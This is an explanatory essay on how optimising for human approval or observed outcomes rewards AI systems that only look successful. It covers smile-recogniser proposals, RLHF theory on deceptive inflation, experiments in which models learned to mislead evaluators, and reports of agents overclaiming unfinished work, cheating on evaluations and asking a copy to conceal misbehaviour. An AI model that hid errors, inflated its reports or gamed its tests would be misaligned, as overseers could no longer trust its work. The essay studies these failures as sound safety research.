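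Small mistakes can add up over a long chain of delegates, as they do over a long forecast. One handover a day makes about 3,650 in ten years. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that nobody later corrects, the chance of reaching the end without one is under 3%. At 1 in 100,000, that chance rises to about 96%. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already run it. What people do today affects who they become tomorrow, and they have always had to trust their later selves to carry on. The proposed method lets an AI system act on those choices as well, and they argue that this need not make the chain less reliable than ordinary life.

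The proposal leaves some problems unsolved. The future is uncertain, so each person has to choose a probability distribution over delegates, and it is not obvious how to combine their opinions. A delegate may also find herself in a bad situation and wish the system had acted differently earlier. And the system must answer questions such as "What would I say next week if you did this today and that tomorrow?" These require conditional forecasts, on which AI forecasters have lagged. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether it is reasonable to expect the system to answer such questions, but they point out that any system that makes long plans must deal with them at least implicitly.

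### An advertisement that works five years later

A chain of daily judgments can miss a change that is too slow or too strange to notice on any one day. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for a woman to watch. Five years later, the woman decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She eats and sleeps normally every day in between, so each day's judge approves the next. If the last delegate is the woman who loves paperclips, the system will rate the advertisement as an excellent idea. Feedback given in hindsight would also rate it as excellent.

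Asking the predictor doesn't help. Christiano and colleagues hope it can answer questions about events a person could understand, but she has no concept of how the advertisement works on her. They rely instead on such effects being rare. Before watching, she doesn't much care which of many advertisements she sees, so the futures that follow from them look equally acceptable to her. In almost all of those futures, she comes to think that a life of making paperclips would be a bad outcome. The system can average over these versions of her without anyone having to identify the manipulation.

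Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements. After 999 of them she would rate the paperclip life at −10, and after the marketer's choice she would rate it at 100. The average is:

(999 × (−10) + 1 × 100) / 1,000 = −9.89

The system would reject the plan. But the method needs a limit on how extreme a rating any one version of her can give. If the manipulated version rated the paperclip life at a million, the average would be about 990 and the plan would win. A majority vote among the versions would avoid this, but it would ignore how much each of them cares.

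The average must also include enough futures that the marketer did not shape. If the marketer had chosen 600 of the 1,000 advertisements, most versions of the person would love paperclips. The AI system must therefore account for what the marketer might have done differently, as well as its own possible actions. Christiano and colleagues call it plausible but far from certain that a system could do this, particularly if it has only general information that somebody may be trying to manipulate her.

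Averaging can also go wrong without a manipulator. People are adapted to a particular mixture of gases at a particular pressure. If most slightly different atmospheres made people lose their reason, too slowly for an observer to notice, a system that averaged people's judgments over many atmospheres would treat the sane judgments as exceptions and adopt the others. Averaging could also fail if one book in a thousand contained an argument that rightly changed its reader's mind, because it would discount her new opinion as it does the love of paperclips.

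Christiano and colleagues would therefore start from the average but depart from it for good reasons, such as evidence that one set of conditions most resembles those in which people have always lived. They would not favor whatever happens by default in the same way, because it may already include the marketer's advertisement. They describe this approach as their current best guess, and making it precise would take much more work.

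## People made to look happy

The vault's owner only needs to know where a diamond is. Suppose she instead asks an AI system to make people's lives go well, and rates its plans by watching predicted footage of those people. She uses the same decision rule, but looks for smiling faces instead of the diamond. Even if the footage accurately shows real people smiling, their lives may be going badly.

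### A machine that values happiness

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed something close to this in a short article, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He argued against controlling very intelligent machines with laws, because laws are ambiguous and he feared a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted to give machines values that would guide their learning. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build this ability into more complex machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

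Hibbard also suggested that machines could learn to forecast people's future happiness and use the forecasts as values. In the vault's terms, a predictor would forecast how people will look and sound, and a recogniser trained on examples would be the judge.

Hibbard himself saw that the deaths of unhappy people might raise the score of a machine maximising average happiness. If three people score 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, the average is 7. If the third person dies, it rises to 9. Hibbard (2006) later suggested, in an email, giving people the lowest possible score after death. With a score of 0 for the dead person, the average would fall to 6. This works only if the machine's score reflects who is dead. If the recogniser mistakes a moving picture of the dead person for a living one and gives it a 9, the average is 9 again.

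### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter in 2006. He asked whether the recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If it did, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky's assumptions contradict each other, because they describe a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

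The assumptions conflict only if the same part of the machine both predicts outcomes and scores them. The predictor may represent the difference between a person and a microscopic picture, while a recogniser whose training ended years earlier gives both a high score, which the planner then uses. Yudkowsky (2006) made a related point in an email to Hibbard. A machine runs its code rather than checking it against what the programmers meant and returning it for correction. While the machine is too weak to make microscopic faces, nobody has occasion to teach it that they aren't smiles. By the time it can make them, there may be so many that the programmers' frowns hardly affect the total.

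In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why training examples alone don't determine what counts as a smile. Suppose people label pictures of smiles as positive and pictures of frowns, cats, cars and boats as negative. The rule "human smiles" fits all the labels, but so does "human smiles and tiny smiley faces", because the training data contains no tiny smiley faces.

The number of rules that fit is enormous. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A rule may count each of them as a smile or not, and *n* labelled pictures therefore leave this many rules:

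2^(2^65,536 − *n*)

Which of these rules a system learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others. Which rule is right depends on what people want to use it for. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though the smile is only painted.

The count doesn't show that a system will learn a bad rule. Machine learning has become far better since 2008 at learning loose human categories from examples. This supports Hibbard for ordinary pictures, and probably for smiley faces too. It is less reassuring about a wide search, which may reach things nobody thought to label and will return one of them if it scores highest.

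Hibbard had already revised his proposal in 2004, replacing the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning and whose reward is the agreement of the people it currently recognises. In the 2006 exchange he asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version, in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, and learns what makes each person happy in the long term.

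Yudkowsky answers in *Magical Categories* that a machine could manufacture agreement too. It could, for example, produce vast numbers of things that its recogniser counts as programmers saying that something is happiness. This is a good objection if apparent agreement from people can retrain the recogniser. It is weaker against Hibbard's stronger version, which assumes that recognition stays as accurate as a human's.

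Even a machine that recognises smiles accurately can produce a bad outcome. Yudkowsky imagines one that has learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix a face in a permanent smile and make copies. One reader thought the tiny faces implausible and suggested an AI that drugs the water supply to make everyone profoundly content. That example is harder to dismiss, because the recogniser makes no mistake about the faces or the feelings, and the happiness is long-term if the drug keeps working.

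### Asking why the people look happy

A picture of happy people can have many causes. Christiano and colleagues list several histories that could produce the same observations as people living well:

- The data may not come from the camera at all.
- The camera's light sensors may have failed.
- The camera may work but point at a moving picture of a person.
- The figures in front of it may be automata built to look human.
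- They may be real people whom somebody has trained to act happy.
- They may be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

Extra cameras help mainly with the first three. A camera at another angle might reveal the screen, but every working camera would correctly show the actors smiling.

When people see footage of others going about their business, they imagine an ordinary history in which the AI system met people's needs and kept them safe, so they carried on with their lives, and working sensors recorded them. In each of the alternatives, someone had to do extra work to make the result look ordinary. For example, a screen in front of a camera can show almost anything, so it will show ordinary life only if someone makes sure it does.

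Christiano and colleagues therefore want to ask *why* the footage looks as it does. Their example is a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. Normally the reason is that nothing happened to it. If someone replaced the chair with another chosen to look identical, that explanation is false, even if people could argue about what makes a chair "the same". The reporter would not have to describe how someone swapped the chairs. Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance", because that answer rules out the ordinary explanation.

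They apply the same test to a person's behaviour. Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7". If tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice, the reporter isn't expected to mention it, since Alice had no explanation beyond randomness. But if she asks for the capital of France and he says "Paris", she assumes he once learned the answer and is recalling it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and computes the answer, her explanation is wrong and the reporter should not confirm it. A smile usually resembles the second case, because people expect it to have a reason, such as good news or the arrival of a friend.

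This approach doesn't require a complete definition of happiness. Christiano and colleagues argue that if it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the reporter doesn't have to be right about borderline cases. This is a reasonable way to detect automata. It is less helpful with someone who has slowly become used to a poor life, because that can happen without anyone interfering with her, and she may not seem unusual to anyone.

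### Four people with the same smile

People who look happy on a recording may be acting under threat, mistaken about their situation, or used to having too little, or their minds may have been altered. A search that scores only the recording has no basis for favoring a good life over any of these. A life arranged for display may even score higher than a good one, as in a marketing world. The judge has three possible sources of further evidence.

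| | Face | Private self-report | Causal history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | Unreliable | Reveals it if the person feels safe | Shows the threat |
| Deceived | Shows real happiness | Shows real happiness, but also the false belief | Shows where the belief came from |
| Adapted to deprivation | May show real contentment | May report contentment, but can reveal what is missing | Shows the deprivation, but not how to judge the contentment |
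| Mind altered | May show real happiness | Comes from the altered mind | Shows crude control, but may miss subtle influence |

Faces are weak evidence even without these complications. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the research, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors concluded that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals. Similar facial movements can also accompany different emotions. A recogniser can therefore detect every smile correctly and still misjudge how people feel. Hibbard wanted to use voices and body language as well, which might help, but people can control those too.

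How much a smile reveals also depends on what produces it. Suppose half the people in a town are happy, and that happy people smile in 60% of pictures and unhappy people in 20%. The chance that a smiling person is happy is then:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

Suppose happy people smile in 60% of pictures, and somebody threatens the unhappy people until they do too. The chance that someone smiling in a picture is happy then falls to 50%, the same as before anyone looked at the picture. A judge who still uses the old figures will think the town has become happier.

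A coerced person knows that her smile is false, so a private conversation can expose the coercion, but she must believe that nobody will pass on what she says. If the system that threatens her also runs the interview, she has good reason to keep smiling.

### The Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt

On 23 June 1944, representatives of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Danish Red Cross and the Danish government visited Theresienstadt, a ghetto for Jews at Terezín in the occupied Czech lands. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's Holocaust Encyclopedia, Nazi authorities prepared for the visit by deporting 7,503 people to Auschwitz between 16 and 18 May and turning part of the ghetto into a facade. Prisoners planted gardens, painted housing, renovated barracks and rehearsed cultural programmes for the visitors.

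The camp's SS commandant, Karl Rahm, and one of his deputies accompanied the delegates through the ghetto that the SS had prepared for them. The International Committee's representative took photographs. In his report, the Committee's delegate, Maurice Rossel, repeated what the SS wanted outsiders to believe. According to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, Rossel wrote that the SS police left the Jews free to organise their own administration. He also called Terezín a final camp, from which people were not normally sent elsewhere.

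According to the Holocaust Encyclopedia, the staging was meant to persuade the delegation that conditions were good and to try to cover up the mass murder of Europe's Jews. The deportations five weeks earlier had shown that conditions were not good. The prisoners who remained could hardly speak freely with the commandant present, and photographs of them could not show what had happened to those who had been deported.

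### Happiness that rests on a false belief

A person who has been deceived into feeling happy isn't hiding any unhappiness. Suppose a woman's son, who lived abroad, has died, and an AI system writes her cheerful letters in his name. Her smile is genuine, and if someone asks her in private, she will sincerely say she is happy. The vault's owner is in a similar position when she admires a false picture of her diamond.

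An interviewer could learn more by asking the woman why she is happy. She would say that her son is well, and the interviewer could check. Self-reports therefore help if they cover what people believe as well as how they feel, but someone must be able to check those beliefs independently. A true causal history would show directly that the letters came from the system.

The woman cares about her son, and she would probably stop calling her situation good if she knew the truth about the letters. A planner that rates her life by her smile has no reason to take account of this. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter might still say that the letters do her no harm as long as she never finds out.

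### People who have got used to too little

People can also be content because they have stopped hoping for more. The philosopher Jon Elster discusses this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In what Elster calls adaptive preference formation, people's wants shift to fit what is available without their choosing or noticing the change. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want what you can have.

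In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although Sen regarded widows in India as especially likely to go without enough food. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes badly undernourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh with no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged the women to think about their conditions, they apparently felt no anger about how they lived and didn't consider it unhealthy.

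A private interview about satisfaction may reveal nothing wrong in such a village. Questions about specific facts work better, because a woman who says her health is fine can still say whether she ate yesterday and how far she walks for water. Sen and Nussbaum therefore judge how well people live partly by what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy and getting an education, rather than by satisfaction alone.

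A planner can exploit adaptation. As a crude model, suppose that:

satisfaction = what a person has − what she expects

If she has 5 and expects 8, her satisfaction is −3. The planner can bring it to 0 by raising what she has to 8 or by lowering what she expects to 5. She will look the same and give the same satisfaction rating in both cases, and lowering her expectations may be much easier.

A causal history would show which of the two happened. It would also show whether the AI system had met her needs, as people ordinarily assume when they see her smile. But knowing the history isn't enough to tell whether her contentment is a bad sign. A climber who takes up gardening after an injury has also changed what she wants to fit what she can do, and most people would admire her for it. Elster's distinction helps, since the climber may have chosen the change, but in many real cases the change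 is only partly chosen. Discounting everything the residents say about their lives would also mean relying on outsiders, who can be wrong too. People mispredict even their own feelings, so a visitor who imagines living in the village may overestimate how unhappy its residents are.

### When the mind itself has changed

If a drug or a device has changed what a person feels, a private conversation with her is no longer independent evidence, because she may honestly say she feels wonderful. Everyone in the drugged town in the reader's example would pass such an interview. An interviewer could compare her answers with what she said or wanted before, but a difference wouldn't show that the change was bad. Someone who takes medicine for depression also feels different afterwards, and may be very glad of it. It matters who chose the change, what she knew about it, and whether she can reverse it.

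The causal history can answer those questions when people understand the change. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to report if tiny computers are operating somebody's neurons to imitate her normal behaviour. They don't expect it to report machines in her brain that could influence her but are currently doing very little. It also wouldn't reveal the advertisement that makes someone love paperclips five years later.

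So the reporter could distinguish a world where people are safe for reasons nobody understands from one where everyone is dead but the cameras still show happy people. It could not guarantee that the living people's values had developed in a way they would have accepted. Christiano and colleagues leave that problem to their method of averaging over the ways a person might have turned out.

### Would an agent rewarded for smiles want smiles?

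Hibbard expected a machine rewarded for human happiness to value human happiness, and Yudkowsky expected it to value some distorted version of the signal. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone can infer a trained agent's motives from its reward so easily. He considers a person who watches an agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever its activities make her smile. People often predict that the agent will eventually paralyse her face into a smile. Turner objects that this prediction assumes a great deal about the motives training has given the agent.

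Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If the agent tells a joke and the person smiles, training may strengthen a tendency to tell jokes when someone is nearby. The agent need not acquire a general goal of causing smiles, let alone one that covers smiles it has never produced. Turner expects training to produce a collection of such tendencies, each active in particular situations. He still thinks something would probably go wrong, though he can't say precisely what, and he can imagine outcomes that are bad but not horrible.

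Other researchers replied that training tends to favour compact solutions. For an agent that must handle many kinds of task, one general planning procedure with a few simple goals might be more compact than a separate habit for every situation. Those goals could still be something other than smiles, such as an earlier event that usually leads to smiles. The reply is plausible, but it depends on a conjecture about which solutions are more compact in a neural network.

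Another reply was that a language model's training text already describes reward, so the model can predict without experience that pressing the button would bring more of it. Turner answered that being able to predict this doesn't make the model act to get reward. He knows that his own brain has a reward system, but he doesn't mainly care about stimulating it. Some defenders of the smile example use it to point out that nobody knows how to rule out such an outcome, and never meant it as a forecast.

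Turner's objection is much weaker against a system that searches explicitly over predictions, because its developers decide what the search maximises. If a smile recogniser gives the predicted footage of a joke an 8 and the footage of a paralysed face a 10, the search returns the plan that paralyses the face. This happens even if the predictor has no motives and was never rewarded for a smile.

Hibbard's proposal combines both methods, since his machines would learn from reward and use forecasts of happiness as their values. The objection applies to what the machines learn from reward. It could also apply to a practical planner, which would use learned shortcuts to decide which plans to consider. If training had shaped those shortcuts to produce jokes, the planner might never consider paralysing a face, even though its recogniser would have scored that plan highest.

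## Training on human approval rewards looking successful

Hibbard's machines would have learned from reward as well as from forecasts. Reward can lead a system to favour what looks good even if it never forecasts anything. RLHF makes highly rated kinds of output more common, so if the person rating the outputs keeps overlooking a kind of flaw, training can make the model produce that flaw regularly.

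An agent can learn to hide its errors without comparing plans or predicting what the judge will see. Suppose it happens to hide them 1% of the time, and the judge rates those attempts higher. If each round of training multiplies the odds of hiding by 1.1, the agent hides its errors 54% of the time after 50 rounds and more than 99% of the time after 100.

Training can reinforce only what the model does, so it can't reinforce a trick that the model never tries. The vault's brute-force search could choose a trick that had never been tried. But the vault's owner could end the tampering by switching off the planner, while a trained habit stays in the model after the ratings stop.

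### True value and apparent value

Lang and colleagues formalize what this kind of training favours. They define a policy's *apparent value* as the value the judge expects, averaged over everything the policy does, and its *true value* as the average of the real values.

In their model, the judge compares two records of the system's work and prefers the first with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (apparent value of first − apparent value of second)))

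The number β measures how reliably she picks the record she values more. With enough comparisons, training can work out the differences in apparent value from how often she prefers each record. Ordinary RLHF treats these as differences in true value, so it favours the policy with the highest apparent value.

The judge can misjudge an outcome in either direction. If she values it at 8 and it is worth 5, the *overestimation error* is 3 and the *underestimation error* is 0. If she values it at 5 and it is worth 8, the two errors are 0 and 3. Averaged over everything a policy does, they satisfy:

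apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

Lang and colleagues then define two ways in which a trained policy can compare badly with the best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy and a higher overestimation error.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower true value than the best policy and a lower underestimation error. It gives up real value and leaves the judge less likely to underrate it.

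Their theorem assumes that each outcome always produces the same observation. Training favours the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent value, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof compares the favoured policy with the best policy. The favoured policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. This difference equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The favoured policy must therefore have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

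The theorem doesn't quantify the value the judge loses. It also describes the ideal result of training, with unlimited comparisons and a judge who follows the formula exactly. Lang and colleagues call this assumption about the judge optimistic and expect problems at least as bad with real people. Neither definition depends on what the system wants. "Deceptive" here refers to the judge's errors and the rating they produce.

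### An agent that hides an error

The agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA can illustrate deceptive inflation. As before, drivers alone are worth 1, drivers plus CUDA are worth 11, and a logged failure is worth −4, but a hidden failure is now worth −5. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

If only the drivers appear in the log, the judge gives a 50% chance that the agent stopped there and a 50% chance that it hid a failure. She therefore values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. That is better than the −4 she gives a logged failure, and with β = 1 she prefers it to the logged failure in about 88% of comparisons.

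| Policy | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide any failure | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The policy that hides failures looks best, although it is worth half a point less than the one that logs them. The judge is already quite suspicious, but the penalty for hiding is so small that training would favour the policy that logs failures only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

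### Paying to make good work visible

Overjustification can be harder to recognise as a fault because it leaves the judge better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student's weekly hour with her adviser. She could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If she reports for the full hour, the adviser learns more about her work, but they have no time to decide what she should do next.

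In their worked example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can also install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The ordinary log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. The agent can ask for a long log that records success, but the judge dislikes reading it. Compared with having Python alone, a success with the ordinary log is worth 5, a success with the long log is worth 4 and a failure is worth −1. The installation again succeeds half the time.

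When the log contains no information about NumPy, the judge has to estimate how likely it is that the agent installed it. The table shows what happens if her estimate is 10% or 90%.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the ordinary log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

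No level of trust makes the best policy win, because skipping NumPy looks the same to the judge as a quiet success and carries no risk of a visible failure. A distrustful judge gets the long log, which loses her half a point, while a trusting judge gets an agent that skips the work and receives credit for it.

### Crediting the rating to what the judge believed

Developers could interpret a judge's ratings correctly if they knew what the judge believed. People praised the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object because they believed it had grasped the object. A system given this information could learn that people value grasping, instead of learning to put its hand in front of the camera.

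Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated versions of the CUDA and NumPy examples, using the judge's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected training found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck, because the ratings had not fully determined what the judge valued.

In the remaining case, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the agent can learn only the average value of the two successes from the ratings. Suppose the judge gives each a 50% chance. The average is 11 if both are worth 11, but also if the success without suppression is worth 1 and the one with suppression is worth 21. An agent that inferred the second pair of values would suppress its error messages. More ratings of the same kind would not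 rule out either pair, because both predict the same choices.

Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined about the judge's values the *ambiguity*. They prove that when there is none, a small error in the developers' account of the judge's beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values. When there is ambiguity, an unlucky inference can lead to a policy even worse than the one ordinary RLHF would choose. They also suggest combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who see everything.

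The correction needs a probability for every possible history behind every observation. Real people don't have such beliefs, and nobody could write them all down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. The value of an outcome and the judge's rating then have the same form:

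value = sum over features of (amount really present × worth of the feature)

rating = sum over features of (amount the judge believes is present × worth of the feature)

Suppose the vault's owner cares about the diamond and the condition of the room. She rates a picture 11 if it convinces her that the diamond is safe and the room is half wrecked, and 10 if it convinces her that the diamond is safe and the room is completely wrecked. A safe diamond is therefore worth 10 to her and an undamaged room 2. She would rate a false picture of the diamond in a tidy room 12. Developers who knew that the diamond was gone and the room was undamaged could correct that rating to 2.

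The developers could not have separated the two values if every picture had led the judge to believe in both features or neither. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations the judge has believed in.

Developers may not know which features a judge uses, either. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can reproduce her values and ratings and leaves no ambiguity of its own. In their example, a judge watches a hand and a button on a small grid from one side. A model that treats every position as different still recovers her values if it assumes that rotating the scene doesn't change them, but leaves some undetermined without that assumption. Broader models are easier to get right, but they may leave more of the judge's values undetermined. Lang and Forré tentatively propose building one from a large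 pretrained AI model and leave the experiments to later work.

All of these corrections require developers to know what really happened when the judge does not. This is realistic when a computer keeps a full record that the judge has no time to read. In the vault, nobody has such a record, so the developers could not have corrected the 12 to 2.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on approval has this effect on real people. They call this the first systematic study of the problem. Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for instance by telling a model to deceive or training it on malicious examples.

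Wen and colleagues hired people to judge a model's output on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write tests and run it. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgments and did not tell them whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

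The question-answering model trained on one of two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from the general preferences of users who compare chatbots online. For programs, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This substitute for human ratings matched people's judgments almost as well as those judgments matched one another.

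Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The table's last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Training | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
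| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After RLHF with the first reward model, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They put in at least as much effort as before RLHF, still using the full three minutes on questions, and spending slightly longer on programs and writing slightly more tests.

The question-answering model already invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsense or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented evidence supported the model's answer, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and its structure was clear enough for evaluators to see that it had missed a condition. The program written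 after RLHF passed only 32.6%, but it passed all three tests the evaluators wrote for it.

A control experiment provides the strongest evidence that the reward was responsible. Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models with true correctness as the reward and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions used for each task. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had after training on imitated approval, so further training doesn't have to make wrong answers this much more convincing.

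The effect may be larger or smaller in other settings. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Most people cannot read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so evaluators had to depend on the model's argument, and with more time they would probably have found some of the errors. However, Wen and colleagues point out that many of the ratings used to train and advertise chatbots come from people who spend about a minute on each. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators and is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

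### Agents that oversell unfinished work

Far more capable systems have drawn similar complaints. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described his experience in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as agents that work for long periods without supervision. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. In its reports, it often gave long lists of completed work, sometimes with neat check marks, and played down or omitted what was missing. It tended to skip the parts that were harder to do and check. Opus 4.6 had the same problem less severely.

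He also used other copies of the AI as reviewers. They judged simple cases reasonably well, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them that an agent had done something it had not. This occasionally happened even when he had told a reviewer to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor measure of progress, partly because runs that cheated got less done but looked better. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that produced milder reviews.

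Greenblatt thinks the main cause is that training rewards the wrong things on tasks that are hard to grade. He doubts that the agents have a coherent hidden goal or are deliberately sabotaging the work. He is reporting his own observations rather than measurements, and he says his tasks are unusually difficult and hard to check. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see much less of this. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought similar behaviour would very probably persist where even experts disagree about the quality of the work.

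### One model with three time horizons

Misleading success can also make a system's capabilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to find the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task ruled out. In some attempts, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

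| How METR scored the detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts can therefore put the time horizon below, at or above 20 hours, depending on how cheating is scored.

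Excluding the cheating also removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The longest tasks take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest estimate is far longer than that. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

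The result doesn't show that human approval caused the cheating. Training on automatic tests could reward the same behaviour, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Training that penalises only detected cheating still rewards the rest. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

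### Overselling or an honest mistake

An agent that overstates its work may simply be wrong about it. The coding agent that said it had fixed some missing database tables apparently hadn't noticed that its code discarded every instruction. Greenblatt also says that in many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem is motivation and how much is ability. The distinction matters because an agent that misjudges its work needs better ways to check it, while one that has learned to oversell needs a different reward.

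The cheating that METR found is hard to explain as a model misjudging its finished work, because believing it has solved a problem wouldn't lead a model to extract a hidden answer. The model could still have misunderstood which methods the task allowed.

Greenblatt's best evidence that agents know more than they report is that they usually admit to unfinished work immediately when he asks whether they followed all the instructions. But being asked may make an agent think something is missing. Suppose an agent reports that 200 tasks are finished when only 100 are, and is then asked this about each one. If it answers "no" for 90 of the unfinished tasks and 10 of the finished ones, it can tell them apart, and its first reports left out something it could have found. If it answers "no" for 90 tasks in each group, the question has only made it doubt itself.

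Even the first result would not show whether the agent knew about the gap when it wrote the report or looked for it only when asked. Developers could test this by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, rewarding one for reports that people approve of and the other for reports that match the record. If the second copy overstated its success less but was no better at the tasks or at finding faults in other agents' work, ability would not explain the difference.

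Wen and colleagues' control comes close to this test, and its result favours learned persuasion over misjudgment alone. It doesn't show that the models could recognise their own wrong answers. The researchers also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did hardly better than chance on the models trained on approval. Those models may not have represented their answers as wrong, or the probe may have measured the wrong signal.

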